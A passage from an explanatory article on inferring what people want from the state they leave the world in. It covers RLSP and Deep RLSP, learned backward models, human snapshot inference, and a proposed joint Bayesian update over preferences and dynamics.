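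In the test that RLSP fails, the vase is well away from the person's shortest route but directly on the robot's. The learner is given the person's starting position, the bottom left corner. The person would have taken their shortest route whether or not they minded breaking vases, so the gradient for the weight on broken vases is close to zero. The prior keeps that weight near zero, so the robot walks over the vase.

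A uniform prior, which makes every starting state equally probable, fixed the failure when it replaced the known start. If the person had started at the purple door, their shortest route to the black door would have gone over the vase, and an indifferent person would have broken it. The intact vase is therefore now evidence that the person was careful. Suppose the vase is in the way from one starting state in five. An indifferent person then leaves it intact with probability 0.8 and a careful person with probability near 1, a ratio of about 1.25 to 1. This evidence is slight, but it is enough to make a robot go around the vase when the detour is short.

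The robot did better with less information, which should make us suspicious of the result. In the researchers' setup, the person did start in the corner and revealed nothing about the vase, so the correct conclusion was that their view of breakages remained unknown. RLSP returns one number per weight, and a weight of zero can mean either that there is no evidence or that the person doesn't care. The robot acted as if the person didn't care. The sampling version would have distinguished the two, giving a wide spread of values if there was no evidence and a narrow one if the person didn't care. Shah and colleagues suggest using such a spread to plan cautiously or to decide what to ask the person.

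Elsewhere the uniform prior mostly weakened the conclusions. In the room with a vase, the penalty on broken vases shrank because many of the added pasts gave the person no chance to break one. The spurious liking for carpets disappeared because many of the new routes avoided them. The weight on apples fell, since the basket might already have held one or two. Only the penalty on broken trains grew, and only slightly, perhaps because some of the new starts were closer to the track. The robot still behaved well in all the tests.

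### How long the person has been acting

The learner also has to assume a value for T. When Shah and colleagues varied it, again with a uniform prior over starting states, the effect of a wrong value depended on the kind of preference.

If the assumed T is too short, the learner remains unsure what the person wants, because one or two actions could have served almost any purpose. If it is too long, the learner's conclusions about what to avoid still hold, because a vase surviving more steps is even stronger evidence that the person was careful with it.

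Assuming the wrong horizon does more harm to conclusions about what to do. Suppose a keen apple picker puts an apple in the basket on half of all steps and a lukewarm one does so on one step in twenty. After four steps, the probability of exactly two apples is 0.375 for the keen picker and 0.014 for the lukewarm one. After 100 steps, it is about 0.08 for the lukewarm picker and almost zero for the keen one. A learner that sees two apples and assumes 100 steps when there were four will therefore conclude that the person hardly cares about apples. A long assumed horizon also made the robot worse at harvesting in the gridworld.

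In the batteries case, performance drops for a stranger reason. The charge left in the train shows that somebody put the battery in two steps before the learner arrived. If the learner assumes the person has been there for 100 steps, the person must have waited until the 98th to do it. Since one battery lasts ten steps, the train would have stood idle for most of that time with batteries lying next to it. Hardly any reward function makes that behaviour likely.

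Shah and colleagues describe RLSP as reasonably robust to T, because at worst the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) call it highly sensitive to T. Both descriptions fit the results, because a wrong T rarely made the robot do worse than one with no inferred preferences, but it could remove most of the benefit of inferring them, especially for tasks the person had left implicit.

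### Limits

RLSP visits every state in every pass, so it only works when there are few enough states to list. Twenty objects that can each be in ten places make 10^20 states. Lindner and Shah later replaced the listing with learned models that simulate backwards in time.

The hand-written features matter more than they might seem to. If the reward could be any function of the state, a reward of 1 for s_0 and 0 for everything else would explain the observation very well, but the robot would learn from it only to leave the room alone. Features such as "number of broken vases" make the reward depend on properties that other states have too. The assumption of known dynamics is just as important, as the toy train shows.

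The formula also treats s_0 as the end of the person's plans. A robot that arrives the day before its owner moves house would find the rooms full of boxes and might infer that the owner likes having them around. When plans are longer than the gridworlds allow, much of what is in a room may be there because of something the person plans to do later.

RLSP assumes one person with one fixed reward, but the state of a shared flat reflects several people's preferences. Shah and colleagues suggest using this by assuming that the residents share background preferences, such as not breaking vases, while each pursues their own tasks. That could also ease the conflict between the inferred reward, which favours the present state, and the robot's instructions, which usually require changing it. The robot would keep the shared background preferences and drop the inferred tasks. Otherwise it might pick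 apples when the person had asked for something else. There is not yet a worked-out method for separating the preferences from the tasks. In the 2019 experiments, they also tried combining the inferred and specified rewards through a prior centred on the specified weights, which performed about the same as adding the rewards.

Even a perfected version would miss preferences that the world satisfies without human effort, such as the one for oxygen in the air.

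### How people read a snapshot

People make inferences of this kind from photographs, half-finished jobs and rooms that others have just left. Chandra and colleagues set out to model how people do this. In their version of the problem, an agent is travelling from an unknown start to an unknown goal g, and the learner sees it at a single point x along the way. By Bayes' rule, p(g|x) is proportional to p(x|g) p(g), and computing p(x|g) again requires summing over pasts, but now over futures as well.

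The snapshot may come from any point on the agent's route, and the route may have any length. A route with n states has a 1/n chance of being observed at any particular state, so the model divides each route's probability by n. The model therefore needs neither T nor the assumption that the observed state is the last one that matters. It would handle the boxes better, since packing could be an intermediate stage.

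An earlier model by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated routes forward from possible starting points and discarded those that missed x. Even on a seven-by-seven grid with two entrances, it needed more than 300,000 simulated routes per goal. Chandra and colleagues instead start at x and work backwards. At each step they sample a previous state, favouring states likely to lead to the current one, and they reweight the result to correct for this bias. They decide when to stop by flipping a weighted coin. The technique comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back towards the lamps because most light that leaves a lamp never reaches the camera. With ten samples per goal, the inferences were comparable in quality to those of the earlier model.

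They compared the model with people in three settings, recruiting 200 participants for each experiment:

- On a simple grid, participants judged which of three gems an agent was heading for.
- On a second grid, locked doors stood in front of the gems, so an agent next to a green key might really be after a blue gem.
- With letter blocks, somebody had been spelling a word when a fire alarm interrupted them. Participants judged which word it was and which blocks the person had touched.

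The model's answers correlated strongly with the participants' in all three. The researchers also measured the gap between each method's answer from ten samples and a settled answer from 1,000, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. The new method's advantage was largest for the blocks, where its average gap was 0.36, compared with 0.99 for forward simulation. On the simple grid with two entrances, both gaps were small (0.03 and 0.06). The settled answers came from the new method itself, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor. When the methods were compared with an answer from 10,000 forward simulations instead, the new method's gap on the grid with doors was 0.31 to 0.41, and forward simulation's was 0.46 to 0.67.

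These results concern a narrower question than RLSP's. The model chooses from a short list of goals and cannot represent an agent's preference against breaking a vase on the way. The participants had also been told the dynamics, since they read the rules, watched a sample video and had to pass a comprehension test before they began. The experiments therefore show how well people simulate a past in a world whose rules they know. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) write in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that this whole family of models needs hand-specified dynamics that seldom hold outside controlled settings.

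Newer evidence suggests that people use quite a lot of physics in these judgements. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) showed 60 participants a set of blocks before and after someone had rearranged them, and asked which of two first moves the builder had made. In other trials, participants saw the first move and judged which arrangement the builder was aiming for. Their model, GenEA, plans with a simulated body in a simulated world with gravity, and assigns higher probability to plans that take less energy. Its answers correlated with the participants' at 0.88. Another 60 people judged whether the builder had used one hand or two, and the model's correlation with their answers was 0.93.

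A version of GenEA without the physics matched people's judgments less well. In one trial, pulling out a red block lets the blocks above it drop into their final places, and an observer who ignored gravity would think the builder had moved those blocks too. GenEA gets its dynamics from a physics simulator that the researchers set up by hand, and its input includes the starting arrangement as well as the final one.

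### Preferences from household scenes since 2025

Robotics researchers have since worked on the practical version of the problem, in which a robot has to put things away as a particular household would. Their systems mostly rely on a language model's general knowledge instead of simulating a past, as RLSP would.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in pictures of spaces such as pantries, fridges and shelves. From the results they built 110,000 test cases, in which a robot sees a partly filled space and has to place the remaining objects as the person who arranged it did. A system called ConSOR, which looks only at the current scene, placed 37% of objects correctly in familiar environments and 31% in new kinds of environment. Their own system, ContextSortLM, also sees earlier arrangements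 by the same person, which a language model summarises as rules. It reached 59%. The extra scenes may not account for the whole gap, because ConSOR doesn't use a large language model. But a system that does use one, and that sees one earlier arrangement chosen at random, reached only 44%.

The system has no transition model. It represents a scene as a list of objects and the surfaces they are on, and treats each pairing as the person's choice. This is nearly right for a pantry shelf, where jars stay where people put them, so leaving out P causes little error. The error is larger when an object's position is an accident. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that a coffee mug left in the fridge can distort the rules their system infers, and they hope to make it ignore such outliers. A model of how mugs end up in fridges would help it identify them.

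Other systems use the present scene similarly. *RoboTidy* (2025) scans which objects are already in which containers, and a language model turns these pairs into sorting rules without asking the user anything. The system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) learns a numerical summary of each user's placements and consults a language model when that summary leaves it uncertain.

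Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, come closer to RLSP in form. They score an arrangement as a weighted sum of four features: whether things fit the space, whether often-used things are within reach, whether related things are together, and whether things are where most people would expect them. The weights differ from person to person, like θ, but they come from a questionnaire that 63 people answered after arranging a kitchen and a living room, rather than being inferred from the arrangement. The planner has constraints on which placements are physically possible, such as objects not overlapping, but no model of how a room came to be as it is.

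The dynamics matter more on a phone or a computer, where one command can have effects that nobody mentioned. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice unstated requirements in the state of a simulated device. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes files that have no backup. Each of the 205 scenarios has hidden rules about what actions do. A language model applies the rules, and the agent has to discover them by inspecting the device and trying actions. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. This understates how well the models would do on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

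Work on physical traces comes closest to simulating the past. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning for AI models, includes questions about what happened earlier in a scene, to be answered from the marks left behind. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) tries to reconstruct the recent past from colour, thermal and ultraviolet images of 100 recorded scenes. A chair stays warm for a while after somebody gets up, so a thermal image can show that a person sat there when an ordinary photograph would not. The system combines such signals with an image generator guided by a vision-language model, which fills in what people were probably doing. Its output is a picture of the past event. Inferring what the person wanted from that picture would still require a model of how they choose.

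## Simulating the past with learned models

RLSP has to visit every state, so it cannot handle large worlds. In a large world, a learner can instead generate a few hundred plausible pasts that end in s_0 and average over them. It can easily sample futures by repeatedly picking an action and working out the next state, but to sample pasts it needs a model that predicts earlier states from later ones. In an unknown world, it has to learn this model from transitions.

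### Three models from the same data

A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s'. A learner can hide any one of the three and train a network to fill it in from the other two, which gives three different models:

| Model | Given | Predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward model | s and a | s' | The person nudges a vase at the edge of a table. What happens? |
| Action-inference model | s and s' | a | The cup was on the table and is now in the dishwasher. What did the person do? |
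| Backward model | a and s' | s | The person has just knocked something over, and there are shards. Where did the vase stand? |

In reinforcement learning, "inverse dynamics" usually means the action-inference model, but Lindner and Shah call the backward model "inverse environment dynamics".

Action-inference models already have a major practical use. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how they label actions in unlabelled video, so that a system can learn to imitate behaviour from footage alone. They need two successive states, though, so a learner that has only s_0 cannot use them.

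### Why a backward model depends on the person

A forward model describes the world alone. If a nudge topples a vase, it does so whoever nudges it and however often. A backward model also depends on who has been acting. By Bayes' rule,

p(s|a,s') = P(s'|s,a) π(a|s) d(s) / Σ_x P(s'|x,a) π(a|x) d(x)

Here d(s) is the share of time the person spends in state s. The numerator is the probability that the person was in s, took action a and ended up in s'. The denominator sums the same probability over every possible previous state x. Only the first factor, P, comes from the dynamics.

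Suppose a vase may stand on the table, the shelf or the windowsill. Wherever it stands, knocking it over leaves the same shards, which end up in the same bin. Two households keep the vase in each place equally often but differ in how often they knock it over there:

| Where the vase stood | Share of the time | First household: chance of a knock | First household: backward probability | Second household: chance of a knock | Second household: backward probability |
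|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 60% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 27% |
| Shelf | 30% | 5% | 30% | 2% | 27% |
| Windowsill | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 45% |

The dynamics are identical in the two households, since a knock always breaks the vase, but the best guess is the table in the first and the windowsill in the second. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, describe backward models as "tethered to a policy" and show that they still depend on the policy when the action is specified. The two households are an example, because both sets of probabilities are already conditioned on the action being a knock.

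The shards don't show where the vase stood. Even a perfect backward model can only reconstruct its position from what the training data implied about the household's habits. A learner that treated this position as new evidence about those habits would be using its own assumptions as evidence.

A network that outputs a single guess and minimises squared error will guess the average of the possible positions, which may be a point in mid-air between the shelf and the windowsill. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a simpler example in which the past is ambiguous even though each action has only one possible outcome. An agent next to a wall may have just stepped up to it, or may have already been there and bumped into it. The paper handles this with a network that assigns a probability to each possible change.

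If only one previous state could have led to s' through action a, the fraction is 1 whatever π and d are, so it doesn't depend on the person. For example, a toy train at the far bend was one step further back along the track a moment ago, no matter who lives in the flat.

Bayes' rule makes preference inference circular. The learner needs the policy π to reconstruct the past, but π is determined by θ, which the learner is reconstructing the past to infer. It can work around this by guessing θ, computing the policy that θ implies, fitting the backward models to behaviour under that policy, revising θ, and repeating.

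### When a world can be run in reverse

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, derive a general condition for running a model of the world backwards. They want to test AI agents in simulated worlds and trace a bad outcome to its origin. Their condition is that, once we know the next state and the action that led to it, the other actions in the sequence add nothing about the previous state:

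p(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_0, …, a_T) = p(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

The broken vase fails this test. If we learn that the person had earlier carried the vase to the shelf, we know where it stood, which we could not infer from the shards and the knock. The toy train passes because we can work out its previous position from its present one.

The condition also holds in any world that receives no actions from outside, and this case makes preference inference possible. If we fix the person's policy and treat their choices as part of the world's randomness, no outside actions remain and we can run the whole process in reverse. But the reversed process is specific to that policy.

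Where the condition fails, Rosas and colleagues propose retrodictive beliefs, which are probabilities for the starting state given everything the agent did and observed afterwards. These exist for any world model, but they require a record of actions and observations, which a robot that has just come through the door doesn't have.

Even in a deterministic world whose rules are fully known, the present state may not determine the past. In *Retrodicting Chaotic Systems*, Dingle, Hamzi and colleagues (2025) study rules such as the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.35, it gives 0.91, then 0.3276, then 0.88111296. Almost every value has two possible predecessors, so an observer who sees only the last number has eight candidates for the first after three steps, and 32,768 after 15.

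Dingle and colleagues rank the candidate starts by simplicity, measured by how far a compression program can shorten their digits. When the true start had only one or two decimal places, it soon ranked far above most of the others. Starts with more digits took more steps to stand out. The researchers call the reason somewhat trivial for the logistic map, where the other candidates are irrational numbers with endless digits. But the method also worked on two maps where many candidates have short expansions. A second method, which looks for candidates far from their neighbours, gave no improvement on those two maps. If somebody had picked the start at random from the candidates, no method could do better than guessing.

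Knowing the rule perfectly gives a list of possible starting states. Narrowing that list requires an assumption about how the starting state arose. For the logistic map, we can assume that the starting state was simple, and for a home, that someone with preferences was choosing the actions.

The studies that Dingle and colleagues review give mixed results on whether the past is harder to infer than the future. One analysis finds that it can be. Another finds the two equally easy to infer for processes whose statistics do not change over time, although they may require different amounts of stored information. In some experiments, the two were equally difficult for people, and in another, participants were better at inferring unseen past events than future ones.

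### Backward models for learning from a known reward

Backward models entered deep reinforcement learning as a way to learn faster when rewards are rare. Once an agent has reached a goal, a backward model can generate other ways it might have got there. *Recall Traces* (Goyal, Brakel and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks to do this. One predicts the action that led to a given state, and the other predicts the previous state from that action and the state it led to. Alternating between them produces a trace that runs backwards from a valuable state, which the agent then learns to imitate. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach over 63% of the area in 155 training steps, compared with 275 without the traces.

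The traces were short, from 10 steps for a one-legged hopping robot to 50 for the four-legged one. Goyal and colleagues explain that longer traces are more likely to depart from anything the agent could do from its real starting point. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* also used short traces, ten steps in a gridworld and five in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, working back from a goal the designers had specified. Its advantage over ordinary learning grew as the goal moved further from the start.

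Chelu and colleagues found that backward models help most in worlds where many states lead into a few, while forward models do better where a few states lead to many. Errors in a backward model can also do less harm than errors in a forward model. When the agent learns something new about a real state, it uses the backward model to find states that might lead there and updates their estimated values. If the model produces a state that doesn't exist, the agent updates the value of that imaginary state, and its estimate for the real state stays the same.

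Neither advantage carries over to preference inference. Having many candidate past states is useful when an agent is propagating information backward from a goal, because the information should reach every state that leads there. A learner inferring what a person did has to choose among the candidates, so having more of them leaves it more uncertain. Errors also do more harm, because the learner treats the simulated past as evidence of what the person wanted. If the backward model generates a step that never happened, the learner infers that the person wanted it.

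### Deep RLSP

Lindner and Shah combined these backward models with RLSP in 2021. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, replaces the list of all states with learned networks. Its preparation takes three steps:

1. A random policy moves a simulated robot about, and the learner stores the transitions.
2. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, turns each state into 30 numbers. These replace the hand-written features f(s).
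3. The learner trains a backward model on 1,000 of the random runs.

It then repeats a cycle, starting from a random guess at θ:

1. Reinforcement learning finds a policy π for the current θ. The algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, also rewards varied choices, which makes π approximately Boltzmann-rational.
2. The learner trains an inverse policy on behaviour under π. This network guesses the last action from the state it led to, and it gives a spread of answers because several actions may have led there.
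3. Starting from s_0, the inverse policy supplies the last action and the backward model supplies the state before it. Repeating this T times gives a past that reaches back to some s_-T.
4. From that s_-T, the learner runs π forwards for T steps.
5. The learner adds up the features along the backward run and along the forward run, averages each over 200 runs, and moves θ in the direction of the difference.

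In symbols, the last step uses

∇ ln p(s_0|θ) ≈ E_backward[Σ_t f(s_t)] − E_forward[Σ_t f(s_t)]

The backward runs show what the person must have done, and the forward runs show what a person with the current θ would do. When the two match, θ stops changing.

The backward and forward runs can differ, even though the backward networks are meant to undo the policy and the dynamics, because only the backward runs have to end in s_0. Lindner and Shah give the example of a vase that is intact in s_0 and a learner that currently guesses that the person likes breaking vases. The vase is intact throughout the backward runs, because a broken vase could not have become whole again. In the forward runs, the policy breaks it. The update therefore lowers the reward for broken vases.

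### Luck that looks like choice

Lindner and Shah leave the exact gradient's correction for luck out of the formula because the correction takes a lot of computation and averages to zero. That average is zero over all the outcomes the person might have met, but not necessarily over only the pasts that end in the observed state.

The earlier one-step example, with θ = 0 and a vase that a step breaks with probability q, shows the effect. The learner finds the vase intact, so the backward runs contain no broken vases, while the forward runs contain q/2 on average. The simplified gradient is therefore −q/2. If a step always breaks the vase, this is −1/2, which matches the exact gradient. Otherwise, the simplified update overstates the evidence because it attributes the vase's survival entirely to the person's choice, when some of it is due to chance. If a step breaks the vase half the time, the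 simplified gradient is −1/4 and the exact one is −1/12, so the evidence looks three times as strong as it is. If a step breaks it one time in ten, the factor is 19.

The simulator in the main experiments is nearly deterministic, so the omission would have done little harm there. It would matter more in a real flat, where cats, draughts and wobbly tables make outcomes less predictable.

### Lengthening the horizon gradually

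Deep RLSP starts with runs of length T = 1 and adds a step when the updates become small or after ten updates, whichever comes first, until T reaches 10. Short backward and forward runs are easier to match to each other, and the backward model's errors accumulate less over them. Lindner and Shah found this gradual lengthening crucial.

Errors can grow especially fast when a model is run backwards. Suppose a marble in a bowl halves its distance from the bottom at every step. In a forward simulation, a 1-millimetre error soon shrinks, because the marble ends up at the bottom anyway. In a backward simulation, the same error doubles at every step and reaches about a metre after ten steps.

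In the exact algorithm, T is the time since a known starting point. In Deep RLSP, the learner can choose T freely because the backward networks are trained on runs of many kinds and contain no information about where the person began. Lindner and Shah compare this to seeing Alice leave San Francisco airport without knowing whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. A wrong T now matters less, but the learner is no longer protected against the empty explanation that the person started in s_0 and did nothing. The learner did not settle on this explanation in their experiments. Giving more weight to backward runs that ended near a plausible starting state made little consistent difference.

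### Results from a few states

The first test used the gridworlds from 2019, with their original hand-written features. Deep RLSP produced the desired behaviour in every world where the exact algorithm had. A simpler method, which rewards the robot for keeping the features similar to those of s_0, failed in several of these worlds. In the batteries world, it inferred that batteries should not be used.

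The larger tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a pendulum to balance upright, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". A policy trained on the true reward played the part of the person. The learner received one state from that policy's behaviour, inferred a reward, and trained a new policy on it, which Lindner and Shah scored by the true reward. They also tested GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a second network cannot tell its behaviour from the example. GAIL received a full transition instead of a state. The scores below are averages over three runs, with standard errors in brackets:

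| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Rewarding similarity to s_0 | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

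For the cheetah running backward, rewarding similarity to a single state, without simulating the past, scored more than twice as much as Deep RLSP and came close to the policy trained on the true reward. With 10 states, this simpler method still beat Deep RLSP, by 12,829 to 7,917. A MuJoCo state includes the speed of every joint as well as its position, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows it moving fast in a particular direction. Rewarding similarity to the snapshot's features therefore rewards running, and inferring this reward requires no model of the dynamics.

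On the pendulum the order reverses, with Deep RLSP averaging 303 and similarity 6. But Deep RLSP's standard error is nearly as large as its average, and scores on this task can't be negative, so one of the three runs must have earned almost all the reward. The same is true with 10 and 50 states. This suggests that Deep RLSP could sometimes learn to balance the pendulum but usually didn't.

The hopper's scores depend heavily on how falls are treated. Deep RLSP learned to hop but tended to fall forward, which ended the run in the first version. GAIL's hopper scored better in that version by standing still or falling slowly.

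### Balancing on one leg

The more persuasive evidence comes from behaviour that is hard to describe with a reward. Lindner and Shah took two skills that another algorithm had discovered without any reward: balancing the cheetah on its front leg while edging forward, and making big leaps. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg and hop slowly forward, although the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. None of the similarity methods produced anything like this behaviour. Given one transition, GAIL balanced the cheetah on its front leg and head, and it hardly moved.

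"Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past" suggests that the balancing state is unusually informative. Its low joint speeds rule out a cheetah halfway through a flip, so the posture must have been the aim. The leap was harder to learn. Given one state of a cheetah in the air at high speed, Deep RLSP learned only an erratic hop, but with 50 states it came fairly close to the original leap.

These are judgements from watching videos. Lindner and Shah also trained a network to tell the learned behaviour from the original, but the results did not separate good imitations from obviously bad ones. The inferred reward itself is also in doubt, because when they trained new policies on it for longer, the jumping cheetah became very erratic and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. Deep RLSP's policies therefore matched the skills better than its rewards did, partly because the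 algorithm had optimised those rewards only weakly. This is a serious weakness for a robot meant to act on what a person wants, since a better planner would behave worse.

### What the simulator supplied

Deep RLSP learned to simulate backwards in time, but it used a simulator with the true dynamics for every forward run. Lindner and Shah also used the simulator to correct each backward run before the learner stored it for training. For each step, they set the simulator to the earlier state, applied the action and recorded the next state it returned. A robot in a flat can't check its backward runs this way because it can't reset the room to a state it has imagined.

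They also tried learning the forward dynamics from the same random runs. The policy and the reward worked inside the learned model but not in the actual environment. A more elaborate model of a compressed state space failed in the same way. Horizons of up to 30 steps gave worse results than a horizon of 10, and the backward runs looked reasonable for about 10 steps before the errors grew. The method therefore did not solve the problem of an unknown environment.

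A pendulum under random control falls over almost at once, so the random data used to train the backward model had no examples of a balanced one. For that task, the researchers added recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum, which gave the learner examples of the behaviour it was supposed to infer. Random movement would also be a poor way to learn about vases in a home, because it could break them.

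By Bayes' rule, the right backward model depends on how the person acts, so one fitted to random behaviour is also wrong for a person who doesn't act at random. Deep RLSP trains its backward model once and doesn't update it as the policy changes. This matters little in MuJoCo, where the action and the next state nearly determine the previous state, but it would matter in the example of the shards in the bin. Retraining the backward model and the features as the policy changed did not help and sometimes made the results worse, apparently because the features shifted and the other networks lost what they had learned.

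Chandra and colleagues avoid this error by reweighting each path, multiplying its weight by its true probability and dividing by the probability of having proposed it. Almost any method of proposing previous states therefore works. For paths that are hard to complete, they also simulate some routes forward from possible starts, store them, and join a backward path to a stored route where the two meet. A learned backward model could supply the proposals, but the reweighting would still require numerical values of P(s'|s,a), so a learner would also need a forward model accurate enough to correct the backward one.

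The person and the robot also had the same kind of body in these experiments. The robot's own random movements therefore showed what the person could do, and the inferred policy could serve directly as the robot's policy. Lindner and Shah note that neither would be true in a realistic application. For example, a robot on wheels learns little from its own transitions about what hands can do with a house of cards.

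### Backward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent backward models are part of research on world models, which are learned forward models that a system can use for planning. Researchers use these backward models for purposes other than inferring preferences.

The closest method in form is the reverse world model in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). The paper extends DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains a policy inside it, by adding a second network trained on the same experience in reverse order. When a user wishes the agent had taken a different action, this network generates an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose that action. The method holds the agent's policy fixed and looks for a state, whereas RLSP holds the state fixed and looks for preferences that would explain it.

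Seventy people watched recordings of a simulated robot failing to make coffee after somebody had tampered with its surroundings. Those who also saw the generated images understood the robot's policy significantly better than those who saw only the recordings. The robot had deliberately been trained to fit one fixed layout very closely, so the reverse model had only a narrow range of situations to reconstruct.

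*Toward Stable World Models* (2025) uses backward prediction to keep a generated world consistent. A system that generates video in response to a player's actions may not keep a room consistent after the player looks away. Additional training teaches the system to predict the previous frame when an action runs in reverse. Some actions, such as firing a gun, have no opposite in the game, so the system learns a numerical code that means "undo this".

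The most recent work, *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026), adds backward prediction and action inference to the forward prediction used to train an existing world model, so that the model's compressed states retain information about what actions change. The success rate rose from 10.9% to 74.9% on a simulated gear-assembly task and from 57.7% to 80.7% on a benchmark with several household-like objects. On two simpler tasks, the gain was within the noise or absent.

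The backward part of this system learns to pick the correct previous state from a training batch of 128, which is easier than generating one. When Zu and colleagues trained it to predict the previous state's exact numbers instead, performance fell. They discard both extra parts after training and plan with the forward model alone. They aim to use the backward part during planning in future work.

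## Learning the dynamics while acting and revising the inferred reward

A robot in a flat doesn't have the simulator that Deep RLSP relied on, so it has to learn how the flat works by moving around in it. Shah and colleagues outlined a procedure for this in one sentence, leaving several steps unspecified. Neither they nor Lindner and Shah built it.

### The loop

A complete version could run as follows:

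1. Before touching anything, the robot records the observed state s_0.
2. It acts and logs each transition: the state, its action and the next state.
3. It fits a model of the dynamics to the log.
4. It uses the model to simulate pasts that could have ended in the recorded s_0.
5. It updates the inferred reward.
6. It chooses its next actions, given what it now believes about the flat and the person.
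7. It goes back to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 and the idea of repeating them come from Shah and colleagues. Steps 1 and 6 are a reconstruction, and so is the rule that step 4 always starts from the recorded s_0 rather than the room's current state. The rule is needed because the robot starts changing the room as soon as it moves. If it put the vase in a cupboard and then inferred preferences from the new state, it would conclude that the person likes vases kept in cupboards.

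An exploration algorithm by Lindner and colleagues comes closest to a working version. It estimates P by counting transitions and revises the reward after each round. However, it queries the person for their action in the states it visits, so it doesn't have to simulate a past.

Shah and colleagues also mention an alternative to steps 4 and 5. The robot could explore, or learn a range of skills, and compare the states it reaches with s_0. If it never fills a basket with apples while exploring, somebody probably filled the basket in s_0. This avoids simulating backwards in time, but full baskets may also be rare in the robot's experience because it can't pick apples.

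### A joint posterior over preferences and dynamics

The robot has two unknowns, the weights θ and the dynamics P. It also has two kinds of evidence, the recorded state s_0 and its own log of transitions, D. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(θ,P|s_0,D) ∝ p(θ) × p(P|D) × p(s_0|θ,P)

The first factor is the prior over preferences. The second is the robot's belief about the dynamics, based on its own experience. The third, which RLSP computes, is the probability that a person with weights θ would have left the flat in state s_0 if P were the true dynamics.

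Shah and colleagues don't give this formula, but it follows from their model and a few assumptions. The robot's beliefs about θ and P must start out independent. Its actions must depend only on what it has already observed, so that the log provides evidence about P but no direct evidence about θ. The person must not have caused any of the logged changes, and must have known the true P when acting.

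The idea of treating the dynamics as another unknown predates RLSP. Tossou and Dimitrakakis recall that two earlier Bayesian methods needed known dynamics, and that their developers had suggested simply adding a prior over the dynamics. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayesian method from 2026, also defines the problem so that the transition function may be unknown along with the reward.

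Adding up over the possible dynamics gives the robot's belief about the person alone:

p(θ|s_0,D) ∝ p(θ) × Σ_P p(P|D) p(s_0|θ,P)

New transitions change the robot's posterior over the dynamics, p(P|D), which changes how much it can infer about the reward parameters θ from the initial state s_0. The robot can therefore revise its estimate of the person's reward without seeing the person do anything.

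### A vase that may or may not be fragile

Suppose the robot finds the vase from the earlier example intact after the person's five crossings, but isn't sure what the vase is made of. From its own experience, the robot believes the vase is fragile with probability q and unbreakable otherwise. Using the earlier figures for a fragile vase, a careful person would leave it intact with probability 0.774q + (1 − q), and an indifferent person with probability 0.031q + (1 − q).

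The ratio of the two measures the evidence for "careful". It is 1.7 to 1 when q is 0.5, 6.2 to 1 when q is 0.9, 19 to 1 when q is 0.99, and 25 to 1 when q is 1. Even a 1% chance that the vase is sturdy lowers the ratio by about a quarter, because that chance is significant compared with the 3% chance that an indifferent person would leave a fragile vase intact.

The intact vase is also evidence about the dynamics. If the robot starts with even odds on fragility and on carefulness, it expects a sturdy vase to be intact every time and a fragile one to be intact about 40% of the time (the average of 0.774 and 0.031). The probability that the vase is fragile therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.40/1.40, or about 0.29. The joint posterior is as follows, with rounded figures:

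| | Fragile | Sturdy |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 28% | 36% |
| Indifferent | 1% | 36% |

The robot is now 63% sure that the person is careful. It needs to store the whole table because the two beliefs depend on each other. If it later learns that the vase is fragile, only the left column remains, and "careful" rises to 96%. If it learns that the vase is sturdy, "careful" falls back to 50%. A robot that stored only the totals, 63% careful and 29% fragile, could not make either revision.

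Weaker evidence has smaller effects. Suppose the robot taps the vase, and the sound correctly distinguishes fragile vases from sturdy ones 90% of the time. If the vase sounds fragile, the probability of "careful" rises to 86%, and if it sounds sturdy, it falls to 52%.

On each pass through the loop, the robot must start again from the prior p(θ) and count the evidence from s_0 once. If it instead multiplied its previous conclusion by that evidence on every pass, ten passes with q at 0.5 would turn odds of 1.7 to 1 into more than 200 to 1, even though the evidence was the same vase each time.

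### One model or many

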